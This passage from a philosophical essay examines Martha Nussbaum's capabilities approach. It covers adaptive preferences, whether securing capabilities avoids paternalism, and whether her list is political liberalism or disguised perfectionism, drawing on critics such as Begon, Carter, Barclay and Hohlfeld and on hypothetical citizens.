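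This is a reasonable answer, because not wanting to do something is different from wanting to be unable to do it. We could find out which the lawyer means by asking whether she would support a law barring married women from legal practice. Her case is harder if staying at home gradually removes the capability. After twenty years she may have no licence, no savings and no professional contacts. If she foresaw this and accepted it, she gave up at least part of a capability, even though no law stops her from working.

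Now suppose that she does support the law. She has had an education, an income and the vote, and she wants the constitution to stop guaranteeing married women the right to practise. Nussbaum can allow for a few people like this, since she needs only to claim that they are rare. She could also suggest that the lawyer is afraid of her husband, that someone has misinformed her, or that she never overcame an emotional barrier to professional life. Any of these might be true. But if the only evidence of a barrier is that the lawyer rejects the item, the claim can't be refuted, because wanting to give up a capability would always count as proof of never having really gained it.

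Somebody also has to judge whether the lawyer's rejection is genuine. Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, discusses whether Nussbaum's method covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. The method would rely on them here if Nussbaum trusted the women who agree with her list and looked for hidden damage only in those who don't.

Researchers could avoid this problem by deciding who counts as having had access before they ask women what they want. They might require eight years of schooling, a personal income and no threat of violence at home, and then ask the women who qualify whether they would abolish the entitlement. Nussbaum's claim would still hold if one in a hundred said yes. If forty did, it would be false for that item, and she could not defend it by finding emotional barriers in those forty afterwards. She might still refuse to let them abolish the entitlement,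 since the other sixty want to keep it, but she would have to accept the forty women's preference as evidence against including that item on her list.

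## Does securing capabilities instead of functionings avoid paternalism?

If forty of those hundred women wanted to abolish the entitlement and Nussbaum kept it anyway, she could still tell them that the state would only provide the opportunity, and each of them could decide whether to use it. Nussbaum thinks this protects people who disagree about how to live, because many of them would support a guarantee but feel violated if they had to use it. Her example is the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in political life but endorse citizens' right to vote. Compulsory voting would force them to act against their faith.

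A government that aims at capability feeds a starving woman but does not interfere with a woman who has plenty of food and is fasting for her religion. If its goal were instead for everybody to be well nourished, it would have to count the fast as a failure and try to end it.

Begon (2017) points out in *Capabilities for All?* that Nussbaum can accept permanent refusals too, such as a monk's celibacy. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined someone who would rather have help building a temple than enough to eat. Nussbaum might let him go hungry for the sake of the temple, but she would insist that a just society enable him both to eat and to worship.

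### What the safeguard rules out

With some exceptions that Nussbaum herself makes, the safeguard prevents officials from forcing people to use the capabilities on her list. They may not force-feed the woman who is fasting, fine the Amish for not voting, or make citizens attend a church the government chooses.

A state that secures capabilities instead of functionings can still tax people for options they reject. The political theorist Eric Nelson, whom Begon quotes, complains that someone who thinks sex is sinful may have to help pay for another person's Viagra. Whether such a tax is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Suppose a villager who rejects modern medicine has to pay ten rupees a year towards a clinic. If officials tax him so that his neighbours can see a doctor, the tax may be unfair to him, but it is not paternalistic. If they tax him because they think he is better off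 with a clinic nearby than with his ten rupees, they are being paternalistic, though only mildly, since he can still refuse to go.

Officials may also interfere with other people to protect someone's options. Nussbaum notes that many women have a legal right to vote but face violence if they leave the house. To give such a woman the capability to vote, a government has to restrain whoever is threatening her, which overrides his choices for her good rather than his own.

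The safeguard against paternalism covers only the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. She regards the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet as trivial, even if riders would pay more for it than most citizens would pay for the vote. A helmet law is a standard example of paternalism, yet on her view a society that passes one does nobody an injustice.

### What it takes to be able to read

To know whether someone is declining an opportunity, we first have to know whether she has it. Nussbaum distinguishes basic, internal, and combined capabilities. A basic capability is something a person is born with that lets her develop further abilities. (Sen uses "basic capabilities" instead for the abilities that matter most urgently, such as being able to get about.) A newborn girl normally has the basic capability to read, though she cannot yet read. After some years of school she has the internal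 capability, and she keeps it even if she moves to a place with no books. She has the combined capability when she can read, has something to read, and lives with people who will not punish her for reading.

Only someone with the combined capability to read can choose not to. A woman who cannot read because she never went to school is not choosing to leave the newspaper on her table unread.

The distinction between opportunity and use is clear for someone who has just learned to read and has a library card, but it is less clear over a lifetime, because people can lose abilities they don't use. Suppose a girl leaves school at fourteen and marries into a house without books. She could borrow some, but she is busy and reads nothing for twenty-five years. By then she may be unable to read the label on a medicine bottle, even though she was always free to read. If the government wants to keep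 her above the threshold, it can push her to practise, which means promoting the functioning, or it can offer her lessons when she wants them. Lessons seem the better policy for reading because adults can learn again. Fasting is different because someone who fasts too long dies, and no later offer of food can restore the capability.

Some capabilities also depend on what other people do. A woman can take part in a village meeting only if enough of her neighbours attend. If they all use their freedom to stay at home, she loses an option she wanted, although nobody has interfered with her.

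### Where Nussbaum requires functioning

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum accepts that governments may require functioning of children, mainly because people often have to exercise a function in childhood to have the mature capability later. A child who had every opportunity to practise reading but always declined would reach adulthood unable to read. On her view, governments may make school compulsory and protect a child's health and bodily integrity whatever the child would prefer. This is paternalism, but few people object to it, because the usual complaint is that paternalism overrides someone competent to decide for herself.

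Nussbaum's exceptions for adults are harder to defend. Begon collects passages in which Nussbaum says the state may sometimes promote functioning directly in health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. Nussbaum writes that health "has value in itself, independent of choice", and uses this to justify safety rules and laws against risky activities such as drug use. She also thinks it is often justified to stop adults from permanently giving up a major capability. Her examples include people who would sell themselves into slavery and women who would choose genital cutting.

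These exceptions have different justifications. When Nussbaum forbids someone to sell herself into slavery, she overrides one choice to protect all the later ones. This is still paternalism, but it is consistent with making capability the goal, because a slave cannot later choose to leave, whereas someone who fasts can still choose to eat. Dignity is an unusual case because the state is largely guaranteeing its own conduct. Humiliation by prison guards is not an option offered to inmates, even if some of them don't mind it, so forbidding it takes no worthwhile choice away.

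The exception for health is different. Nussbaum could have argued that illness destroys other capabilities, which would sometimes be enough to justify interference. But if health has value independent of choice, a government has a reason to interfere even with a man whose unhealthy habits leave him able to do everything else on the list. He has the opportunity to be healthy and has decided against it, but the safeguard does not protect that decision.

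### Polly, and what schools should teach

Ability and outside conditions may not be enough to give a person a real choice. *Educating for Autonomy* (Ferracioli and Terlazzo 2014) describes a woman called Polly, whose religious community considers rape a serious wrong but believes it cannot happen within marriage. After having several children, she is tired and wants to control further pregnancies. Her religion leads her to think birth control is not an option, and she does not protest when her husband has sex with her without her consent. The law where she lives prohibits marital rape, and her community would not threaten her if she went to court.

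Ferracioli and Terlazzo think Nussbaum would have to say that Polly has the capabilities for bodily integrity and reproductive choice and has decided not to use them. They disagree, because in their view someone who forgoes a functioning because she does not see herself as entitled to it lacks the capability altogether. Elsewhere, Terlazzo makes the stronger claim that a person must see the value of a functioning to have the capability for it, but the joint view requires only that Polly see the functioning as something she may choose.

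In Polly's case, the argument that securing capabilities avoids paternalism works better for birth control than for rape. She has not consented to what her husband does, so a government that prosecutes him is protecting her from someone else and need not treat the law as an option she has turned down. The government has a harder task with birth control, because it can only provide access and leave the decision to her.

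Polly thinks using contraception is wrong, just as an Amish man might think voting is wrong, yet Nussbaum counts the Amish man as having the capability to vote, so it is fair to ask how the two differ. Ferracioli and Terlazzo accept that Polly might hold the same moral beliefs after a better education, but she would then also believe that she is as entitled as anybody else to make up her own mind about them. By this test, the Amish man has the capability to vote if he thinks it is up to him to decide whether his church is right about voting, and lacks it if that has never occurred to him. The test is reasonable, but an official could not apply it by looking at whether either of them votes or uses contraception.

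Ferracioli and Terlazzo's remedy is schooling. They start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which requires freedom from coercion, a set of options, and the mental capacity to choose among them. Nussbaum rejects Raz's view that the state should treat autonomy as part of a good life. She endorses a more limited "political" autonomy, which protects people's freedom to leave one view for another and gives children the chance to learn about alternatives. Ferracioli and Terlazzo read her as including freedom from coercion and a set of options but not the mental capacity, which Polly lacks. They want public schools to develop this capacity by teaching children that people who live differently deserve respect, and by giving them enough self-esteem to see other ways of life as open to them. They assign this task to the state because they think it would be disrespectful to make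 parents teach their children that it is acceptable to live in ways the parents consider wrong.

A political view of the list of capabilities was supposed to avoid claiming that people should direct their own lives, since some religious communities deny this and value deference to elders or clergy. Ferracioli and Terlazzo answer that the state can promote autonomy in the whole of life without claiming that autonomous lives are better. It only needs to claim that someone with the capacity for autonomy is less likely to miss what she has reason to value, even if she values obedience. A gay teenager who sees that he could live openly may still decide not to, out of respect for religious norms he cares about.

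This answer mostly changes the state's reason for teaching the lesson, not the lesson itself. If Polly's parents believe that God forbids her to refuse her husband, a teacher who tells her that she is morally entitled to reject this contradicts them, whether the school values autonomy for its own sake or for its results. Ferracioli and Terlazzo accept that schools will sometimes have to teach what a doctrine denies, and they argue that Nussbaum accepts this too. She says that teachers should not tell pupils that argument is better than faith for solving all of life's problems. But she also says that public schools may use rational argument to undermine demeaning stereotypes, and stereotypes about what wives owe their husbands are often religious teachings too.

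Ferracioli and Terlazzo use India as an example to show that legal guarantees are not enough. Its constitution promises women equality and its laws prohibit prenatal sex tests, but the latest census when they wrote showed the lowest ratio of girls to boys under six on record. A clinic there had advertised abortions with the slogan that 500 rupees today would save 50,000 tomorrow, referring to the cost of a daughter's dowry. This is good evidence that equal legal rights can coexist with contempt for girls, but weaker evidence for the proposed schooling, since parents who feel entirely free to choose might still want to avoid paying a dowry, and Ferracioli and Terlazzo concede that autonomous decisions can be deeply sexist.

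### Four critics and a violin

Critics have attacked Nussbaum's position on paternalism from opposite directions. Richard Arneson argues that if our ultimate concern is how good people's lives are, a capability that improves nobody's life is pointless, which suggests that she should promote functionings. Begon replies that justice can require giving someone an opportunity that does her no good. For example, denying someone the vote would be wrong even if she neither valued it nor wished to use it.

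Other critics think that Nussbaum already promotes too much. *Capability Paternalism* (Claassen 2014) examines the claim that capability theorists will promote capabilities as a rule and functionings only as an exception. Claassen derives five categories of promoting functionings from Nussbaum's remarks about the exceptions, and he considers them more or less unavoidable in a capability theory. The number of categories does not measure how much paternalism there is, since compulsory schooling affects every citizen and a ban on voluntary slavery affects hardly anyone. But if the categories are unavoidable, Nussbaum cannot remove the paternalism just by dropping an unpopular example such as drug laws.

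Deneulin, in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, argues that policies based on the approach cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. That would make them perfectionist but not necessarily paternalistic, since a government can promote a view of the good without overriding anyone's choice, as with the village theatre.

*Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (Carter 2014) makes the most radical criticism. It distinguishes three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings and finds some paternalism in all of them. Carter thinks capability theorists move between these accounts because their fear of paternalism leads them to emphasize capabilities, while their fear of fetishism leads them to emphasize functionings. Fetishism here is roughly the mistake of valuing opportunities regardless of what people get out of them.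 Carter proposes a fourth account, in which freedom also has value independently of what it is a freedom to do, and argues that only this account would remove all traces of paternalism.

As Begon reports the argument, Carter would, as far as possible, give people cash instead of specific capabilities. Suppose a woman cannot walk, and a $10,000 operation would enable her to. A government that aimed at functioning would make her have the operation. Nussbaum would offer it and let her refuse, but she would then get nothing instead. Carter would offer her the money, which she could spend on the operation or on a violin.

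Begon objects that the capability approach entitles people to specific capabilities, not to whichever ones they would prefer. This describes the approach correctly but doesn't answer Carter, who is asking why anyone should accept it. Carter is right that officials are being paternalistic if they refuse the woman her violin because they think walking would be better for her. But they could have another reason. Scanlon used the temple case to argue that how badly a person wants something does not determine how strong a claim she has on other people's help. Taxpayers may owe the woman help with getting about but not with her music, just as a friend who offers you a lift to hospital has not promised you the taxi fare to spend as you like. A government that reasons this way is limiting what it asks of taxpayers, not judging what is good for her. It still has to explain why mobility creates a stronger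 claim than music, and Nussbaum's explanation would rely on the importance of mobility in a human life.

### Control instead of functioning

Begon agrees with Carter that Nussbaum is too specific, but she thinks the problem can be fixed without turning capabilities into cash. Her objection concerns people who cannot perform a functioning and do not miss it. Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity, the third item on her list. Asexual people have no sexual desire, so Begon argues that many of them cannot have this capability, however free they are. If a treatment existed, a government could offer it and say that it had given them the opportunity. Begon has no objection to the offer itself, which some people might welcome, but she objects to justifying it on the grounds that nobody can live a dignified life without the opportunity. Even if an asexual woman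 is free to refuse the treatment, the government has still told her that her life as it is lacks something essential to dignity.

Begon therefore wants people to agree on which parts of life they must control in order to lead a dignified life, whereas Nussbaum asks which functionings are essential to one. A celibate and a believer in free love can agree that each person should control her own sexual life, although they disagree about what she should do with it. In her earlier thesis, *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon calls this version of the approach strictly anti-paternalist.

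Deafness is a good test case. The fourth item on Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses. If this means being able to hear, a government can meet its obligation to a deaf woman by offering her a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. If she prefers to live as a deaf person, she has turned down what she was owed. On Begon's version, she is entitled to what she needs to have the sensory experience she wants and to keep control of the rest of her life. That could include an implant, but also education in a suitable medium, an interpreter and visible traffic signals.

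Nussbaum's approach could already provide much of this, because an interpreter helps the deaf woman to vote, study and work, which are all on Nussbaum's list. But Nussbaum would still have to explain why hearing is on the list too. If she says that every dignified life needs the opportunity to hear, she insults the deaf woman, and if she says that hearing is one valuable option among several, she has more or less accepted Begon's proposal.

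The proposal has more difficulty with a deaf baby. Implants generally do more for spoken language when children receive them early, so waiting until the girl can decide for herself makes one of her options worse, while operating now makes the decision for her. Nobody can give a baby control over her sensory experience, so somebody else has to judge which choice will leave her with the better range of options, and this requires a view about how much hearing is worth. Begon's version respects adults more consistently than Nussbaum's, but it doesn't remove the need for paternalism towards children.

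Unlike Nussbaum, Begon would allow a consenting adult to undergo genital cutting or to have a healthy limb amputated, and she considers this a merit of her view. She admits that we can identify the important domains only by considering the valuable things people may do in them. But she answers that each domain contains many such things, so no single one has to be necessary for everybody.

Begon's proposal would also change which adaptive preferences a society has reason to discount. The society would have no reason to discount the asexual woman's indifference to sexual satisfaction, because sexual satisfaction would no longer be on the list. A habituated preference not to have control would remain suspect. The villager who has always assumed that reading is for men may well have this preference, if she also assumes that her husband should decide what she learns.

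Polly is a difficult case for Begon as well as for Nussbaum. Begon would let people use their control to choose a life in which they seldom exercise it, so she would respect a woman who had considered the alternatives and decided to defer to her husband. Polly behaves the same way, but as far as she knows, she never had a choice. If people must really have this control, Begon's view requires the kind of schooling that Ferracioli and Terlazzo recommend.

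## Is the capabilities list political, or perfectionism in disguise?

Schools that teach children to decide for themselves how to live will offend parents who think God or the elders should decide. Nussbaum believes even these parents can accept her list of capabilities, because it is political and takes no side on what makes a life good. Many of her critics think the list still expresses a particular ideal of human life, which she has only relabelled as political.

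### Rawls on permanent disagreement

Rawls developed the idea of a political conception in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he asked how a society could stay just and stable for generations when its citizens disagree profoundly about religion, philosophy and morality. As Hohlfeld (2025) explains in *Pluralism, Perfectionism and Political Neutrality*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, Rawls thought this disagreement was permanent and attributed it to "burdens of judgment". The evidence on such questions is complex and hard to assess, and people weigh it differently, partly because they have lived different lives. So careful, honest people can study religion for decades and reach opposite conclusions. Rawls calls this reasonable pluralism and regards it as the normal result of letting people think freely.

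A comprehensive doctrine is a view that covers much or all of life, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. If a government bases its constitution on one of them, it makes everyone else live under principles they may reasonably reject. Rawls wants governments to use a political conception instead, which covers only society's basic institutions and does not rely on any one doctrine. He compares such a conception to a module that fits into many doctrines. For example, a Catholic might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. When people support the same principles for their own moral reasons, they have an overlapping consensus. This is more stable than a truce, which either side might break once it is strong enough to win.

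Rawls wanted principles that could become the object of such a consensus. He did not claim that one exists or is sure to form. He needed agreement only from reasonable citizens, who offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if the others do. Because they accept the burdens of judgement, they don't use the law to impose their own doctrine. Rawls excluded doctrines that deny people's equality or reject basic liberties, and thought a liberal society might have to contain them like war or disease.

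A political conception can make moral claims and name some goods. Rawls's conception assumes that citizens are free and equal, and he lists "primary goods" that they need, such as basic liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. So having a list does not by itself make Nussbaum a perfectionist. The test is whether citizens could accept the list without first accepting someone else's view of the good life.

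### How Nussbaum changed her justification

Before she became a political liberal, Nussbaum published a 1992 article subtitled "In Defense of Aristotelian Essentialism", which set out the functions "in terms of which human life is defined". *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy* (Katzer 2010) describes how she consulted myths and stories from many cultures in this period. She also asked which changes a being could go through and still be human, and what must be present before we recognize a life as human. She called the result a "thick vague conception of the good" and held that governments should enable people to live by it.

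Even then she presented the list as the product of people's own reflection on their lives, not as a metaphysical truth, and she expected wide agreement on it. But she argued from a view of the good human life to the duties of government, so someone who rejected the view had little reason to accept the duties.

Around 1998 Nussbaum changed her approach. In *Sex and Social Justice* (1999) she wrote that any universalism with a chance of persuading modern people must be "a form of political liberalism". *Women and Human Development* (2000) presents the list as a freestanding conception for political purposes only. She now starts from the dignity of each person and asks readers to imagine a life without a given capability and judge whether it would be worthy of that dignity.

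The list changed much less than its justification, which makes critics suspicious. Thomas Wells, whom Hohlfeld quotes, thinks Nussbaum has kept the perfectionist substance of her account. But the continuity is weak evidence that the list is still perfectionist, since people often find better reasons for something they already believe. At least one conclusion also changed. In 1995 Nussbaum wrote that her account implied that severely damaged infants are never human, even if they have two human parents. By the time of *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she held that any child born to human beings has full human dignity, whatever its abilities.

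### Being tolerated is not enough

Nussbaum made her main case against perfectionist liberalism in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011), later published in Spanish as *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político* (Parte I, 2016; Parte II, 2017). Her targets, Isaiah Berlin and Joseph Raz, were both pluralists about value, meaning they thought many incompatible ways of living are good. Berlin blamed much of the fanaticism of the twentieth century on the belief that there is one true answer about how to live. Raz added that autonomy is the central value, and he wanted to base religious toleration on both pluralism and autonomy.

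A state founded on Raz's ideas could be very permissive and would not have to close convents or ban sermons. Nussbaum still objects to it, because most believers think pluralism is false. A devout Baptist thinks her religion is true, not just one of many equally good options, and a convinced atheist may feel the same way about atheism. Sławiński (2017) reports in *Liberalizm Marthy C. Nussbaum* that Nussbaum argues people become second-class citizens when their institutions rest on beliefs they cannot accept in good conscience. The government may tolerate them, but it tells them every day that they are wrong, and Nussbaum says Raz would also let it try to convert them. She compares this to an established church, even though the official doctrine is secular. In a later article, she accuses Mill and Raz of trying to replace existing religions with a religion of utility or autonomy.

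Two countries could have identical laws, but one constitution guarantees freedom to choose a way of life "because self-directed lives are the best" and the other "because all citizens are equal". A nun who has vowed obedience has the same rights in both countries, but in the first her government officially regards her life as inferior. Nussbaum thinks this injures her even though nobody has stopped her from doing anything.

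Raz could reply that his pluralism counts many religious lives as good, but that would not satisfy a nun who thinks her faith is true. Still, every constitution contradicts somebody's beliefs. The second country's constitution contradicts those of a man who believes in a hereditary caste system, and he may care about caste as much as the nun cares about obedience. Nussbaum would say that the nun is reasonable and the man is not, because only the nun respects her fellow citizens as equals. Nussbaum's argument against Raz therefore depends on what "reasonable" means.

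Nussbaum thinks Rawls was partly wrong about what makes a doctrine reasonable. He expected a reasonable doctrine to be more or less coherent, to guide people when values conflict, and to belong to a tradition that changes slowly in response to reasons. Nussbaum points out that these requirements would exclude astrology, New Age religion and a good deal of Christianity. The doctrine of the Trinity is meant to be beyond the grasp of reason, and in the *Paradiso* Dante compares himself to a geometer who fails to square the circle. She would call a doctrine reasonable if reasonable citizens hold it, and would judge the citizens by whether they respect one another, not by how well they reason. She thinks they should not check whether their neighbours' beliefs make sense. This is hard to reconcile with her rule that society should ignore some habituated preferences, because to apply the rule somebody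 has to ask how people came to want what they want.

Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, defends perfectionists by arguing that an adequate account of respect for persons must include some intellectual standards as well as ethical ones. If so, Rawls was right to include them, but Nussbaum loses her reason for saying that perfectionists cannot respect people properly. Suppose one mother opposes a vaccine because she has read the trials and weighs the risks differently, and another opposes it because of her horoscope. Both may respect their neighbours, but officials seem to owe the first mother an answer to her argument and seem unable to owe the second quite the same thing.

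Wall also imagines a liberal conception of justice that we could present either as a consequence of a comprehensive doctrine or as a freestanding module. He thinks the module has drawbacks. A likely one is a loss of candour, because a minister who supports religious freedom out of a love of autonomy would have to leave out her main reason. And telling people frankly why you think they are wrong can be a way of respecting them. This point about respect is more convincing for two neighbours arguing than for a constitution, because a nun can answer her neighbour on equal terms but has to live under the constitution whether or not anyone listens to her. Wall's argument gives us reason to doubt that perfectionists lack any account of respect, but it does not resolve the nun's complaint.

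### Barclay's objection and Nussbaum's answer

Nussbaum's argument against Raz could also apply to her own list. She describes the capabilities as requirements of a "truly human" life, and she gives practical reason a special role in organizing the others. Susan Moller Okin, whom Hohlfeld quotes, objected to her "highly intellectualized conception of a fully human life". Almost everyone wants to avoid starvation, whatever else they believe, but it is less obvious why a constitution should guarantee two other items on the list, play and a life with concern for animals and plants, unless its drafters had a particular picture of human flourishing.

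Linda Barclay made the best-known version of the charge in 2003. As Sławiński summarizes her article, she thinks Nussbaum is a comprehensive liberal whose central value is individual choice. Barclay notes that Nussbaum calls the capabilities valuable in themselves, whereas Rawls treated primary goods as means to whatever people value. She also finds a tension between choice and the idea of a fully human life. Friendship has to be voluntary, so a government should only make it possible. But if a fully human life includes friendship, a woman who rejects all friendship has a poorer life, and Nussbaum does not want to say that. Barclay is also unimpressed by the hope that people around the world will come to accept the list, since everyone who proposes political principles hopes for that.

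Nussbaum replied the same year. She agreed that her view has moral content, but said that this content is a minimum people can add to many different doctrines. She had taken ideas from Aristotle and Marx without their metaphysics, just as Rawls had done with Kant. She also thought Barclay had missed a change in Rawls's later work, which tied the primary goods to a conception of the person and so brought them close to capabilities.

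In the most useful part of her reply, on practical reason, Nussbaum distinguishes three elements in the Enlightenment idea of moral autonomy: that morality does not need God, that each person is the final judge of her own conduct, and that people should reflect critically on their lives. She thinks religious people must reject the first two but can accept critical reflection, and she puts only critical reflection on the list. Governments secure only the capability for such reflection, so a soldier who follows orders or a monk who obeys his abbot is not failing to live as he should.

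Nussbaum could answer the point about friendship in a similar way. A government only has to agree that it would wrong a solitary woman by making friendship impossible, for example by keeping her in solitary confinement for years. It can agree to this without judging whether her life is poorer for being solitary. This answer seems right, but it makes the phrase "truly human" unnecessary, and Nussbaum's view would be more convincing without it.

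As evidence that a worldwide consensus is possible, Nussbaum cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. People from different nations and religions agreed on it while disagreeing about the reasons, as the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain emphasized. The Declaration supports more of her list than one might expect, since it includes a right to rest and leisure, but it doesn't mention other species. However, signing a document doesn't prove agreement with it. Katzer notes that more than 160 states had ratified the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, but thinks a considerable number of those who sign human rights documents only pay lip service to them.

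### Does the list rest on the good life or on equality?

Katzer doubts that an account of what is good for people could ever lead to liberal principles such as free speech, non-discrimination and democracy. Most of the world's stories come from unequal societies, and many of them present inequality as natural. Livy's parable of Menenius Agrippa, which compares society to a body, implies that people can live well in the place where birth has put them. Nietzsche thought the highest kind of life involved mastery over others. Nobody could conclude from such sources that a good life requires an equal vote.

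Katzer thinks Nussbaum can get liberal principles only by asking people to start from equal human dignity. He sees nothing wrong with this, but equal dignity is a moral premise about what people owe one another, and it supports the liberal items on her list better than any account of the good life does.

If he is right, Nussbaum can answer the charge of perfectionism more easily for some items than for others. The vote, liberty of conscience and equal treatment all follow from the idea that citizens have equal standing, regardless of which kind of life is best, but a right to play does not. Equal standing implies at most that a law giving leisure to some people should not deny it to others. Nussbaum could argue that children who never play develop badly and that exhausted adults cannot take part in politics, but play would then be a means to other capabilities and would not need its own place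 on the list.

Brooks, in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, also thinks the list contains too much for an overlapping consensus. Roman Catholics would not accept a right to reproductive choice at the outset, and the Puritans did not regard leisure as a good. He would let citizens argue about such matters in public, using reasons that others can accept, instead of settling them beforehand. He suggests that the list would fit better elsewhere in Rawls's theory, as a fuller account of the primary goods. Sen had wanted to put capabilities there, but Rawls objected that primary goods were "not anyone's idea of the basic values of human life". Brooks believes Nussbaum's version can meet this objection because it has definite items and a threshold.

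Brooks's criticism is better than his remedy, which does not solve the problem. Rawls's primary goods are part of a political conception that all reasonable citizens should be able to accept, so a Puritan who cannot accept play in an overlapping consensus cannot accept it as a primary good either.

Hohlfeld defends Nussbaum, with reservations. He argues that a short list can be as controversial as a long one. Rawls's picture of citizens as free and rational largely omits emotion, care and nature, which matter a great deal to some feminists and to African philosophers who write about ubuntu, an ethic of relationships. More people might therefore recognize themselves in Nussbaum's richer account.

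But someone who thinks Rawls left out care can usually accept his list and ask for more, whereas someone who rejects play cannot accept a list that includes it. Suppose that 95 per cent of reasonable citizens would accept each of the ten items, and that their objections are unrelated. The share who would accept the whole list is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In reality the same people would probably object to several items, so the share would be higher. Still, adding an item raises the share only if some people would reject the list without it.

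Hohlfeld also defends the cases in which Nussbaum lets governments promote functionings, such as compulsory schooling. Following the political theorist Alan Patten, he treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, so a political liberal can allow occasional exceptions without becoming a perfectionist. This argument is plausible, but Hohlfeld applies it only to policies that don't affect the constitution's essential principles. Nussbaum wants the capabilities to be constitutional guarantees, so the argument cannot justify listing a capability that reasonable citizens reject.

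Hohlfeld accepts Begon's criticism of the list and recommends her solution of guaranteeing control over areas of life. He also points out that Nussbaum considers the list open to revision, so she could remove an item that proved too divisive. That would help a future version of the list more than the present one.

### Three citizens

It is easier to judge whether people could agree on the list by considering particular people. Agnes is a contemplative nun who has vowed poverty, chastity and obedience. Jakob belongs to a farming sect that takes its children out of school at fourteen and disapproves of amusements. Daniel believes that God has made husbands the heads of their households. The test is whether they could agree that every citizen is entitled to each capability, even if they don't want it for themselves.

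All three can probably accept life, bodily health and emotions. The other seven items are less straightforward:

| Item | Agnes | Jakob | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bodily integrity** | Yes, unless it includes a right to abortion | Yes | Only if he thinks a wife may refuse her husband |
| **Senses, imagination and thought** | Yes | Depends on how much schooling it requires | Yes |
| **Practical reason** | Yes, because a vow must be free | Yes for adults, but he distrusts lessons in it for children | Yes, if wives may reject his view of marriage |
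| **Affiliation** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people with equal dignity may have different roles |
| **Other species** | No objection, but why in a constitution? | The same | The same |
| **Play** | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| **Control over one's environment** | Yes, though she owns nothing | Yes, though he does not vote | Only if wives may vote, work and own property without permission |

Agnes has given up much of what is on the list, yet she can accept nearly all of it. She thinks marriage and property are good things she has sacrificed, and she doesn't want to take them from anyone else. Her church considers a forced vow invalid, so she has a religious reason to want every woman to be able to think about her life and say no.

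Abortion is different. Nussbaum has tried to derive a general right to abortion from the list, but Robeyns, whom Hohlfeld cites, doubts that she can do this and still be a political liberal. Telling Agnes that she need never have an abortion doesn't help, because she believes that abortion kills someone else. She can believe this without denying that women are equal citizens. To call her unreasonable, Nussbaum would need to show that Agnes is wrong about the moral status of a fetus, and this is the kind of question on which Rawls expected reasonable people to disagree. Nussbaum could leave abortion to the legislature, but then the list would guarantee less than she thinks women are owed.

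Jakob's case is difficult because the entitlement to education belongs to his daughter, and the government will make her use it. Nussbaum calls the schooling of Amish children "a truly hard case". She would protect religious schools, and weigh the burden on parents' religion against the state's interest in the equality of its citizens. Jakob can agree that every child should learn to read and know that she may leave the sect, but not that his daughter is entitled to four more years of preparation for a life outside it that he hopes she will never want.

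Jakob could still endorse the list as Nussbaum words it, because it promises only an "adequate" education. She deliberately lets each country decide how many years that requires, and people who agree on a right to free speech also disagree about its limits. But if Jakob accepts the word "adequate" and would reject every threshold the government is likely to set, he has not agreed to much.

Jakob is not obviously unreasonable either. He wants the same rule for all parents and does not want the law to make other people's children become farmers. Nussbaum could say that he fails to respect his daughter as a future citizen. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how many options a girl needs to grow up as anyone's equal, and Nussbaum and Jakob disagree about that.

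Daniel's answers depend on what he wants from the law. He may believe that a wife who defies her husband is committing a sin but has every legal right to do it, just as many people think adultery is wrong but don't want the police to deal with it. If so, he can accept the whole list. But if he wants the law to give husbands control over their wives' earnings or bodies, he is rejecting bodily integrity, affiliation and control over one's environment for half the population, and both Rawls and Nussbaum would call him unreasonable.

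### Is it fair to call Daniel unreasonable?

This second Daniel can complain that the consensus is rigged. But Nussbaum's test of whether people are reasonable is whether they respect their fellow citizens as equals and offer them fair terms, which doesn't depend on the list of capabilities. Daniel fails this test because he asks women to live on terms that he would refuse for himself. His complaint would be right if "reasonable" meant "willing to accept the list", since it would then be trivial to claim that all reasonable people could accept the list.

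Daniel may answer that respecting a woman means holding her to the role God gave her. Nussbaum has no proof that he is wrong. As Katzer argues, her reasoning starts from equal dignity, and someone who rejects that premise will not be persuaded by the conclusions she draws from it. Rawls is in the same position, and so is anyone else who thinks political principles should treat citizens as equals. So Nussbaum does, in a sense, beg the question against Daniel, but this is no more damaging to her than to other liberals.

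An objection to the list is more damaging when the person making it accepts equality. A Puritan who wants to leave play out of the constitution offers everyone the same terms, including himself. So does a woman who likes animals but considers concern for them a private matter. Both are reasonable by Nussbaum's own definition, so she cannot dismiss their objections without changing the definition to suit the list. She can remind the Puritan that he doesn't have to play, or even approve of play, to agree that other people are owed the opportunity. Some Puritans might accept this, but one who thinks that nobody should pay taxes for other people's idleness would not.

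### Three senses of perfectionism

People mean different things when they call the list perfectionist. Nussbaum distinguishes perfectionism in the content of political principles from perfectionism in their justification. Hohlfeld, drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Quong, separates the question of what political principles are based on from the question of whether the state may promote valuable ways of living.

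The list is perfectionist in content, because Nussbaum thinks health and education matter even for people who are satisfied without them. It can still be political, since a political conception can include some ideas of what is good for citizens. Rawls's conception also includes such ideas, though his list is shorter and more modest.

Government policies based on the list are mostly not perfectionist, because citizens may decline what the government offers. Health is an exception, since Nussbaum treats it as valuable independently of choice.

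The justification matters most of the three, because Nussbaum objects that Berlin and Raz base the state on a contested doctrine. Her own 1992 account did the same. Her later account avoids this for conscience, political participation, equal treatment and safety from violence, which she can defend by appealing to equal citizenship. She can defend food, basic health care and literacy similarly, since people need them to take part in society and to live by almost any doctrine. Play, concern for other species and opportunities for sexual satisfaction are harder to defend without a view of what makes life go well. She could leave these to ordinary legislation, where Rawls allowed such views more influence, as in decisions about arts funding.

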